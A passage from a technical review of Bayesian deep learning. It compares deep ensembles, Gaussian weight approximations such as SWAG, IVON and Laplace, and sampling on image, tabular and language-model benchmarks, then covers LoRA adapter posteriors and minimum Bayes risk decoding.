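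Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, added a different kind of randomness to each member. Their best version on images used dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal network outputs to zero, during both training and prediction. They compared ensembles of 50 networks with the HMC samples from the 2021 study, using one forward pass per member.

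| Data | Ensemble | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.8% | 92.5% | 0.100 |
| | With dropout | 90.8% | 94.1% | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 62.8% | 71.4% | 0.298 |
| | With dropout | 68.5% | 77.2% | 0.222 |

Dropout brought the ensemble closer to HMC on both datasets. But Balabanov and colleagues had tuned the dropout rate to match the HMC results, which on a new problem would require running HMC first. The best kind of randomness also depends on the task. On a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, ordinary dropout did worse than no dropout, while a version that randomly switches between two learned sets of weights came closest to HMC.

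On CIFAR-100, the ordinary ensembles in the table chose a different class from the reference for more than a quarter of the images, so even a 50-member ensemble can be a poor approximation on a harder task. On CIFAR-10, their total variation was 0.100, compared with 0.115 for the ensemble in the 2021 study, which used the same architecture but a different training procedure. That difference of 0.015 suggests that how the members are trained can matter nearly as much as the choice between an ensemble and the Gaussian, which differed by 0.021 in the 2021 study.

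### Close to the posterior or good on the test

Agreement and total variation measure how closely a method's predictions match the posterior predictive, which depends on the chosen prior and likelihood. A test score measures how well the predictions match the correct labels. If the prior and likelihood suit the data poorly, the method closest to the posterior predictive may not have the best test score.

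Suppose the posterior predictive gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for a certain kind of input, while one method gives 0.62 and another gives 0.9. The first method is much closer to the posterior predictive. It also has the lower expected NLL if "yes" is right for 60% of such inputs, at 0.67 against 0.98. But if "yes" is right for 90% of them, the second method has the lower expected NLL, at 0.33 against 0.53.

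On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average had the best accuracy and log score of all the methods in the 2021 study, so in that case a closer approximation has better predictions to copy. On corrupted versions of the same images, with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities, it does not:

| Source | Method, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | One HMC chain against the other two | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
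| | Single network | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| | Diagonal Gaussian | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| | Fixed ensemble | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Balabanov and colleagues | Ordinary ensemble | 78.5% | 79.8% | 0.206 |
| | Ensemble with dropout | 76.3% | 83.1% | 0.164 |

A method that reproduced the HMC average exactly would classify about 71% of these images correctly, six percentage points below the fixed ensemble from the same study. When Balabanov and colleagues added dropout, their method came closer to the reference but lost two points of accuracy. Lowering the temperature of the posterior, which moves away from the exact Bayesian answer, made the HMC predictions considerably more robust. These results are evidence against the competition organisers' expectation that more faithful approximations will be more reliable and accurate in practice.

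Even on ordinary images, a method that comes closer to HMC can reproduce one of its faults. The HMC average was underconfident, which gave it a calibration error of 0.059. The dropout ensemble was almost as badly calibrated, at 0.057, while the ordinary ensemble's error was only 0.028. The exact posterior has some advantages on unfamiliar inputs. When Izmailov and colleagues mixed photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 test images, HMC's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble.

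### Sampling that starts from ensemble members

HMC at this scale is only a research tool, but Sommer and Rügamer argue in their 2026 position paper that sampling has become practical because it no longer has to start from random weights. One trains an ensemble as usual, then starts a separate chain from each member. Training quickly finds regions of low loss, the chains explore around them, and the prediction averages over the samples from all the chains. Sampling then takes about as long as the initial training.

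*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) reports results for a fixed ensemble and for long-run sampling. With an 11.2-million-weight ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had a log score of −0.30 and an accuracy of 90.0%, while sampling reached −0.26 and 91.4%. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer on a small subset of ImageNet, sampling raised the log score from −0.99 to −0.77, but accuracy stayed at 77%. In the ImageNet test, sampling improved the predicted probabilities more than the choice of class, as averaging over draws from a Gaussian does.

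Sampling has a larger advantage on a small regression problem about aerofoils. A single chain of 1,000 samples had about the same log score as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train even on ten processor cores. Thorough exploration from one starting point therefore matched 34 further training runs, although Wilson and Izmailov had argued that a point in a new basin contributes more than another point in the same one. The network had only three hidden layers of 16 neurons, so the number of samples needed to match an ensemble may be very different in larger networks.

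These are all test scores, so they don't show that the samples are closer to the posterior than an ensemble is. One reason for doubt is that, as Sommer and Rügamer note, a chain in high dimensions stays near its starting point. The number of chains in each region then depends on where training ended, just as in a fixed ensemble. The chains add the spread within each region that a fixed ensemble lacks, but they don't correct the proportions between regions.

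Prediction is the main practical obstacle. Ten chains of 1,000 samples each require 10,000 forward passes per input, which take as long as 1,000 passes when ten cores share the work. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even with parallel computation. The samples also take up storage, about 45 gigabytes for 1,000 copies of the ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight. Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving most or all of the samples to disk and later compressing them into a smaller, more informative set, but they present this compression as a research priority rather than a solved problem.

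They also respond to several objections, the most serious being that nobody can tell whether the chains have reached the posterior. They concede this and call sampling an approximation too, but argue that it often predicts better than approximations that assume a fixed shape for the posterior. That is a reasonable argument for using the method, though it rests on performance rather than faithfulness to Bayes' rule. They also defend samplers that skip HMC's accept-or-reject step. They argue that in large networks the step rejects so many proposals that having too few samples does more harm than the small errors the step would remove.

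Another objection is that some simpler approximations provably recover important features of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer answer that the proofs often need assumptions that fail when the posterior has many peaks. They respond to the complaint that variational and similar methods fit more easily into ordinary training by saying that the main obstacle for sampling is a lack of good software. They accept that those methods may scale better in some respects, but think sampling's better predictions make up for this when training takes similar resources. They agree that most users can't store many copies of the very largest models, but note that most users can't train such models either. Their proposal is mainly for networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights.

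## Which average predicts better on test data

On image benchmarks, averaging over five independently trained networks usually gives better predictions than averaging over 64 or more weight samples from one Gaussian. Putting a Gaussian around each network improves small ensembles, but it mostly hurt ensembles of ten or more in the most thorough experiment on the question. Few of these comparisons match the two methods on training time, storage and number of forward passes, and some results reverse when these are matched.

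### How many networks a set of draws is worth

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) measured each averaging method by its deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks a fixed ensemble needs to reach the same test log score. If one network has a log score of −0.30 and an ensemble of three has −0.25, any method that reaches −0.25 has an equivalent of three, whether it averages ten predictions or 100. They tested variational Gaussians, Laplace approximations, SWAG, dropout and other methods on image classification. Most of them averaged dozens of predictions but only matched ensembles of a few networks.

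Ashukha and colleagues compare log scores only after temperature scaling, which divides a network's class scores by one fitted constant. To avoid using up training data, they fit the constant on half of the test set, score the other half, then swap the halves, and they repeat this for five random splits. Without temperature scaling, a Gaussian can get a better log score because its predictions are less confident, an effect that a single constant can also produce. After scaling, ordinary single networks matched the variational, Laplace and dropout versions in most cases on three of the architectures. Scaling can also reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, averaging over randomly altered copies of each photograph made an ensemble's log score worse before scaling but better after it.

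Ashukha and colleagues deliberately left training time out of the deep ensemble equivalent because faster training methods would soon make a comparison of training times obsolete. A Gaussian posterior that scores the same as an ensemble of three networks may therefore still take the least training time to reach that score if it needs only one training run.

### Results under distribution shift

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared methods on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. For example, the test photographs of wild animals come from new camera locations, and the test product reviews come from new reviewers. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on five tasks and trained from scratch on the sixth.

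On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single Gaussians, though on the animal photographs a single SWAG Gaussian classified about as well as a fixed ensemble. Replacing each ensemble member with a Gaussian improved the results only slightly. On the sixth task, estimating wealth from satellite images, the differences in accuracy were within the noise, but the ensembles were better calibrated.

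On the two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of reviews, an ensemble of several fine-tuned networks was no more accurate than a single network and almost never better calibrated. The most accurate methods were variational, including Bayes by Backprop applied only to the last layer. The algorithm by Wu Lin and colleagues that IVON builds on was significantly less accurate than Bayes by Backprop.

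Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members started from the same pre-trained weights and converged to the same solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the members of their image ensembles also started from the same weights, except in their last layers. Short training is also an unlikely cause, since training took 84,000 updates on the toxic comments and 97,000 on the animal photographs. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the failure may be specific to that architecture.

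The ensembles took several times as much training as the single Gaussians. This extra training improved the predictions on images, but on text the ensembles predicted no better than one network could.

Seligmann and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 predictions with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the 2021 reference study. In that study, a fixed ensemble came closer to the samples than a diagonal Gaussian did. In Seligmann and colleagues' comparison, single Gaussians from SWAG and from IVON's predecessor came closer than the fixed ensemble, and ensembles of these Gaussians came closest. Whether a fixed ensemble or a single Gaussian comes closer therefore depends on the method used to learn the Gaussian.

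Shen and colleagues tested IVON on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. IVON did best when the corruption was mild, but SWAG clearly beat it when the corruption was severe.

### Draws, networks and Gaussians on CIFAR-10

The most direct comparison comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. The last three columns of the table follow from the network's 272,000 weights and the formulas given earlier. The last row assumes 64 draws from each of the five Gaussians.

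| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Training runs | Stored numbers | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.27 million | 1 |
| IVON mean weights | 92.53% | 0.256 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.27 million | 1 |
| SWAG, 64 draws | 92.45% | 0.230 | 0.024 | 1 | 6.0 million | 64 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.54 million | 64 |
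| Five SGD networks | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 | 5 | 1.36 million | 5 |
| Five IVON Gaussians | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.029 | 5 | 2.72 million | 320 |

The five-member ensemble beat the average of 64 IVON draws by 0.86 percentage points in accuracy and 0.021 in NLL. It used five times the training and two and a half times the storage, but less than a tenth of the forward passes. If only one training run is possible, the choice is between IVON and a single SGD network, and IVON is clearly better. If forward passes are limited, the ensemble's advantage grows, because five draws from the Gaussian would predict worse than 64.

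Five IVON Gaussians had the best accuracy and NLL, but they differ from the five SGD networks in both the optimiser and the use of Gaussians. IVON's mean weights were already 0.67 points more accurate than an SGD network, and the five Gaussians were 0.80 points more accurate than the five SGD networks. Better training may therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy. Averaging the predictions of the mean weights from five IVON runs would separate the two effects, but Shen and colleagues do not report this test.

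Independent runs and draws also improve predictions in different ways. Going from one SGD network to five raised accuracy by 1.71 points and lowered NLL by 0.090. Going from one IVON Gaussian to five raised accuracy by almost as much, 1.66 points, but lowered NLL by only 0.040, probably because averaging over draws had already reduced IVON's overconfidence and left less for the additional runs to correct.

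### Why averaging can make predictions underconfident

The five IVON Gaussians had the best NLL in the table but more than three times the calibration error of one Gaussian. Averaging tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence. Lowering confidence helps when the members are overconfident, but lowering it too much makes the average underconfident.

Suppose one member gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and another gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.7. The averaged probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, so the confidence of the average is only 0.55. In general,

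highest averaged probability ≤ average of the members' highest probabilities

with equality only if some class is the top choice of every member. If each member is well calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy. The ensemble's mean confidence is then at most the members' mean accuracy. Any gain in accuracy from averaging therefore leaves the ensemble underconfident.

A single IVON Gaussian had an accuracy of 92.7% and a calibration error of 0.008, so its mean confidence was at most 93.5%. If all five Gaussians are like this one, their average also has a mean confidence of at most 93.5%. Its accuracy is 94.4%, so it would be underconfident by at least 0.9 percentage points.

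The usual calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues introduced a signed version, which averages accuracy minus confidence without taking absolute values, so a positive result means underconfidence. On their tasks, ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single solutions. When the single solutions were fairly well calibrated, the ensembles tended to be underconfident.

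Temperature scaling can correct much of this by dividing the scores by a constant below 1. For an average, the logarithms of the averaged probabilities serve as the scores. For example, a constant of 0.8 changes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.85 and 0.15. The NLLs in the CIFAR-10 table do not include this correction, which would probably help the five Gaussians more than the five SGD networks because the Gaussians have a larger calibration error.

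### Ensembles of up to 20 Gaussians

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether a Gaussian around each member improves an ensemble. They used five combinations of dataset and network:

- CIFAR-10 with a smaller and a larger residual network
- CIFAR-100 with the smaller one
- SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, with a small text network trained from scratch
- QM9, a set of molecules whose energy a network has to predict.

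For each combination, the researchers trained 30 networks from different random starts. They fitted SWAG and a last-layer Laplace approximation around every network, and built 30 random ensembles of each size from 2 to 20. Each ensemble of Gaussians averaged 200 draws, divided equally among its members. The table gives mean log scores, which can be positive on QM9 because there they are logarithms of probability densities.

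| Data | One: ordinary | One: SWAG | One: Laplace | Twenty: ordinary | Twenty: SWAG | Twenty: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | −0.222 | −0.180 | −0.208 | −0.139 | −0.143 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | −0.215 | −0.146 | −0.187 | −0.120 | −0.127 | −0.127 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |
| SST-2 | −0.412 | −0.401 | −0.412 | −0.388 | −0.397 | −0.388 |
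| QM9 | 3.091 | 3.152 | 3.126 | 3.356 | 3.382 | 3.355 |

SWAG improved the log score on every dataset when applied to a single network, but with ensembles of 20 networks it made the score worse on every dataset except QM9. The differences for ensembles of 20 are small, and the usual error bars probably understate the uncertainty because the 30 ensembles are far from independent. Each was drawn at random from the same 30 networks, so two ensembles share about 13 members on average.

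The ranking changes in the CIFAR-100 results. They include IVON, which Jordahn and colleagues ran separately because it affects which solution training reaches as well as the spread around that solution.

| Members | Log score: ordinary | SWAG | IVON | Calibration error: ordinary | SWAG | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.953 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.865 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
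| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.814 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | −0.795 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.785 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.067 |

The ordinary ensemble's calibration error falls and then rises, as expected if the ensemble goes from overconfident to underconfident. The single Gaussians are already well calibrated, so averaging several of them increases the error from the beginning.

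Jordahn and colleagues chose the width of each Gaussian to give that model alone the best log score, which in effect calibrates the members individually. They suggest that tuning the members jointly might work better. Temperature scaling could also change the ranking. With 20 members, the SWAG ensemble was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100 (79.4% against 79.2%), so underconfidence may explain its worse log score.

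They tested several other explanations:

- **Too few draws.** The log scores had levelled off by 200 draws, so sampling error was not the cause. Dividing the draws equally among the members helped slightly compared with choosing a member at random for each draw.
- **Equal mixing weights.** They fitted a separate weight for each member on held-out data. The fitted weights were almost exactly equal on both CIFAR datasets, so unequal weights had nothing to offer.
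- **Gaussians that are too wide.** They multiplied all the covariances by a common factor between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, each standard deviation is about 3% of its original size, and the draws nearly coincide with the mean weights. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the log score in nearly every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width could beat both the full Gaussians and the ordinary ensemble, though by less as the ensemble grew.

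Some of SWAG's benefit comes from the centre of its Gaussian rather than its spread. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps only that centre, the mean of the recorded weights, and uses it as one ordinary network. Ensembles of 20 SWA networks had better log scores than 20 SWAG Gaussians on QM9 (3.424 against 3.382), on CIFAR-100 and with the smaller network on CIFAR-10. The SWAG Gaussians did better on SST-2 and with the larger network on CIFAR-10.

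A more flexible shape than a Gaussian did not reliably help either. Jordahn and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are learned invertible transformations, to reshape the last-layer Laplace Gaussian to fit the posterior more closely. In ensembles of 20 on CIFAR-100, the log score got worse as they added transformations, from −0.779 with none to −0.820 with 30. On QM9 it improved, from 3.355 to 3.406. The Gaussian shape is therefore not the only reason the added uncertainty hurts.

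Ensembles of Gaussians were very slightly better than ordinary ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by mixing in house numbers or the other CIFAR dataset for the image networks, financial news for the text network, and molecules from another collection for QM9. The ensembles of Gaussians had a higher AUROC even with 10 or 20 members, but usually a worse log score on familiar data. The best method varied between datasets.

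IVON's results depended heavily on the task. It did well with the smaller image network, but on SST-2 a single IVON Gaussian had only 65.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary network. On QM9, its training did not reach a meaningful solution. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that more tuning would have helped, but tuning IVON takes a lot of computation because every new setting requires training from scratch.

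### What changes when the costs match

Jordahn and colleagues compare ensembles with the same number of members, but a member with a Gaussian takes more training. For the smaller image network, ordinary training took 100 epochs, and fitting a Gaussian with SWAG added another 100. They also tried 21 learning rates for each network, so the search took 2,100 epochs per Gaussian, enough to train 21 additional networks without Gaussians.

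Even without the search, one SWAG Gaussian took as many epochs to train as two ordinary networks. The two networks had the better log score, at −0.175 against −0.180 on CIFAR-10 and −0.885 against −0.960 on CIFAR-100. With the larger network, SWAG had the better log score, at −0.146 against −0.161 for two ordinary networks. SWAG added only 25 epochs to a run of 200, so the two networks took almost twice as much training.

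Storage favours ordinary networks over SWAG. SWAG kept 100 deviations for the smaller network and 25 for the larger one, so one Gaussian took more space than 20 ordinary networks. An IVON Gaussian takes as much space as two networks. With the smaller image network, the comparison at equal storage is:

| Prediction | Forward passes | CIFAR-10 log score | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 log score | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
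|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One IVON Gaussian | 200 | −0.179 | 0.007 | −0.953 | 0.017 |
| Two ordinary networks | 2 | −0.175 | 0.014 | −0.885 | 0.019 |

Averaging two ordinary networks gave better log scores than averaging samples from the learned Gaussian, with a hundredth of the forward passes, though the Gaussian was slightly better calibrated. The amount of training was probably about equal, because the IVON settings came from Shen and colleagues, who trained for 200 epochs. Interpolating between the scores for one and two networks shows that the Gaussian matched an ensemble of about 1.9 networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, a measure called the deep ensemble equivalent. Temperature scaling would probably lower both numbers, since a single network is much more overconfident than the Gaussian.

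A last-layer Laplace approximation reruns only the last layer for each draw, so 200 draws can take little more computation than one ordinary prediction. Jordahn and colleagues recommend methods of this kind when memory rules out a larger ensemble. The approximation works best with few classes, because its full covariance matrix grows quickly with the size of the last layer. With 256 inputs and 100 classes, the layer has 25,700 weights and the matrix has 660 million entries.

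### Networks that read whole tables

In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues compared all three approaches on TabICLv2, a table-reading network described earlier. They trained four smaller versions of it on synthetic tables and tested them on 30 real classification datasets. The next table gives the relative improvement in log score with 1,000 and 10,000 rows of examples. A 3% improvement would raise a log score from −0.450 to about −0.437.

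| Weights | Fixed ensemble, over its average member | IVON, 8 draws, over its mean weights | IVON, 64 draws, over its mean weights | Long-run sampling, over the fixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | +3.10% / +2.65% | +2.38% / −0.13% | +2.48% / −0.24% | +0.27% / +0.35% |
| 2 million | +2.89% / +2.56% | +0.52% / −0.14% | +0.65% / −0.04% | +0.37% / +0.42% |
| 7.5 million | +2.67% / +2.82% | +0.42% / −0.31% | +0.44% / −0.14% | +0.07% / +0.08% |
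| 9 million | +1.69% / +1.81% | +0.23% / −0.13% | +0.18% / −0.06% | +0.27% / +0.32% |

The fixed ensembles, which had eight members (four for the largest network), improved predictions at every network size and with both row counts. Averaging IVON's draws helped only with 1,000 rows, and it helped much less in the larger networks. Part of that decline may come from narrower Gaussians, because Hülskamp and colleagues chose an effective sample size ten times as large for the largest network as for the smallest.

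Each method in the table has its own baseline, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the final predictions. Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that a fixed ensemble provides most of the attainable gain when inference compute is matched. Eight draws and eight members take the same number of passes, but the IVON networks trained for much longer than a single member did. Their mean weights may therefore have been a stronger baseline, leaving less room for averaging to improve the predictions.

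| Weights | Steps for one IVON run | Maximum steps for one member | Maximum steps for the whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 300,000 | 18,000 | 144,000 |
| 2 million | 200,000 | 24,000 | 192,000 |
| 7.5 million | 200,000 | 33,000 | 264,000 |
| 9 million | 200,000 | 42,000 | 168,000 |

One IVON run took about as many total steps as a whole ensemble, except at the smallest size, where it took twice as many. A fair comparison would use the two final log scores on the same datasets, which the percentages don't show.

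A larger test on 170 datasets gives IVON's log scores themselves, for three of the sizes:

| Weights | Mean weights | 1 draw | 8 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | −0.4464 | −0.4558 | −0.4493 | −0.4489 |
| 2 million | −0.4463 | −0.4488 | −0.4470 | −0.4459 |
| 9 million | −0.4338 | −0.4360 | −0.4332 | −0.4329 |

Averaging predictions over 64 weight draws made no statistically significant difference compared with using the mean weights, and accuracy changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. The smallest network did slightly worse with the draws, although they had improved its results by 2.48% on the 30 datasets with 1,000 rows. One possible reason is that 137 of the 170 datasets have more than 1,024 training rows, the number in the synthetic tables used to train the ensembles' members.

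Long-run sampling, started from the trained ensemble members, improved on the ensemble by at most 0.42%. It added about 9% to 17% to the maximum number of training gradients, but it kept ten samples per chain, so prediction took ten times as many passes. The samples came from a cold posterior (temperature 0.01). A second sampler mostly made the predictions worse, even after an extensive search over its settings.

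Hülskamp and colleagues then trained eight full-size networks with 27.5 million weights each and averaged their predictions. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification datasets in one benchmark, and its best member on 27 of them. On 85 regression datasets from another collection, the best member had a slightly lower error than the ensemble (0.4536 against 0.4548), but identifying that member required the test results.

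The eight-member ensemble was also compared with the official version of the network, a single model trained for longer. The benchmark rates methods by Elo, a score based on pairwise comparisons. The individual members scored between 1460 and 1514, the ensemble scored 1552, and the official network scored 1575. The difference between the ensemble and the official network was within the margin of error. The ensemble took about 1,386 GPU hours to train, compared with an estimated 467 for the official network, and needed eight times as much computation per prediction. It was still faster to produce because its members were trained in parallel.

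## Language models: adapters, generated text and draws from one basin

The ensembles that beat a single Gaussian on image benchmarks mostly consisted of networks trained from separate random starts. With large language models, people usually fine-tune one pretrained model instead, so every member of an ensemble starts from the same weights. In several tests with this shared start, draws from one Gaussian do about as well as an ensemble.

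### A Gaussian over adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a pretrained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have only 65,536 at rank 8. The pair is called an adapter. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model.

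In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2.51 billion weights, by training 921,600 adapter weights. A diagonal Gaussian over the adapters needs 1.8 million numbers, while one over all the weights would need 5 billion. At two bytes per weight, a stored draw of the adapters takes 2 megabytes and a draw of the whole model 5 gigabytes. Training also needs gradients and running averages only for the adapters.

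*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes a posterior over adapters as far more tractable than one over W₀ and says it still covers uncertainty in the full weight space. That coverage is only partial. W₀ stays fixed and draws change W only by matrices of rank r or less, so q leaves out the uncertainty that remained after pretraining.

A Gaussian over A and B also does not give a Gaussian over W, because the product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. Doubling A and halving B leaves W unchanged, so adapters have the same kind of curved sets of equivalent weights as the two-weight network described earlier.

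### Multiple-choice questions

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used IVON to train adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. They compared IVON with AdamW and two other Bayesian methods, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A alone. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around adapters trained with AdamW and predicts with the linearised network. The table gives averages over six sets of multiple-choice and true/false questions.

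| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 1.74 | 0.187 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.80 | 0.133 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.65 | 0.101 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.65 | 0.109 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Laplace with some correlations | 79.2% | 0.55 | 0.082 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4% | 0.69 | 0.199 |

IVON's mean weights account for all of its gain in accuracy and nearly two thirds of its reduction in calibration error. Averaging over draws accounts for the rest of that reduction. BLoB's draws and the correlated Laplace approximation are better calibrated than IVON's draws, but less accurate than AdamW. The diagonal Laplace approximation has lower accuracy and higher calibration error than AdamW.

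AdamW is a weak baseline for predicted probabilities. On one dataset with two options per question, its accuracy was 70.3%, but its NLL was 3.27, worse than the 0.69 from always giving each option a probability of 0.5. Ten IVON draws reached 1.04, also worse than 0.69, while BLoB's draws reached 0.67 and the correlated Laplace approximation 0.60. Temperature scaling might correct much of AdamW's overconfidence without any draws, but the comparison does not include it.

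IVON's results also benefit from pruning. After training, Cong and colleagues zeroed the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances in each matrix, which a draw would disturb most. Their earlier tests, in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), used the larger Llama-2-7B without pruning. There, ten draws lowered the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.106, but accuracy fell from 78.9% with the mean weights to 77.8%. SWAG had a better NLL than IVON's draws (0.60 against 1.11) and a slightly lower accuracy of 77.2%.

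Later work has applied Gaussians to the adapters of larger models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports better NLL and competitive accuracy on models with up to 30 billion weights, with about 1.2 times the usual training time.

Ensembles of adapters also need little storage. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) found that averaging independently trained adapters improved accuracy and calibration. Either different random starts or different data orders were enough to make the members differ. But a single Gaussian can match a small ensemble's accuracy. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on similar questions. Over five datasets, one adapter had a mean accuracy of 87.2%, while a BLoB Gaussian and an ensemble of three adapters both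 had 88.1%.

### Averaging tokens or whole texts

A multiple-choice answer is a single prediction, but a language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. With M sets of weights, one can average the probabilities of whole texts or average at every token:

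whole text: (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ p(yₜ|y₁…yₜ₋₁,x,wₘ)

token by token: Πₜ (1/M) Σₘ p(yₜ|y₁…yₜ₋₁,x,wₘ)

Suppose the text is a date with two tokens, a month (May or June) and then a day (5 or 6). The first set of weights gives "May" a probability of 0.9 and, whatever the month, "5" a probability of 0.8. The second set gives "June" a probability of 0.9 and, again whatever the month, "6" a probability of 0.8.

| Text | First set | Second set | Whole-text average | Token-by-token average |
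|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| May 6 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| June 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| June 6 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Token-by-token averaging gives "May 6" a probability of 0.25, although neither set of weights gives it more than 0.18. As in the earlier example of two patients, the same unknown weights apply to every outcome, so the whole-text average is the posterior predictive if the weights come from the posterior.

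One can also compute the whole-text average one token at a time by weighting each set by the probability it gave to the text so far. After "May", the first set has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so "5" gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Multiplying by the 0.5 for "May" gives 0.37 again.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that uncertainty measures based on token-by-token averages were better at detecting wrong outputs than measures based on whole-text averages.

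### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Nobody can compute averages for every possible text, and sampling alone does not identify the best one, because two sampled translations rarely match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead chooses the sampled text that is most similar to the others:

chosen text = the y′ in H that maximises Σ u(y,y′) over all y in H

Here H is the list of sampled texts and u is a similarity score. Suppose there are three translations, with a similarity of 0.8 between the first and second, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the second and third. Their total similarities to the other two are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.4, so MBR chooses the first. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MBR becomes a majority vote.

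Daheim and colleagues extend MBR to several sets of weights in three ways:

- **Pool the texts.** Every set of weights writes some texts, and MBR compares all of them with each other. Four sets that write ten texts each need 40² = 1,600 comparisons.
- **Compare within each set.** MBR compares each text only with others from the same weights, then adds up the scores of any text that several sets produced. Four sets can then write 20 texts each for the same 1,600 comparisons.
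- **Average the tokens.** All the sets write each text together, using averaged token probabilities. This needs the fewest comparisons, but every set has to run at every token.

The first two methods need only the texts, so they also work with commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities.

The next table gives results for pooled texts from the fine-tuned Gemma-2B. All columns use the same number of comparisons. The draws come from one IVON Gaussian, and the ensemble uses the mean weights of four separate IVON runs. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure word overlap with a reference text.

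| Task | AdamW | IVON mean weights | 4 draws | 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 19.93 | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish to English, BLEU | 14.75 | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 33.63 | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Dialogue summaries, ROUGE-1 | 46.47 | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-1 | 67.88 | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |
| Sentence similarity, error (lower is better) | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.269 |

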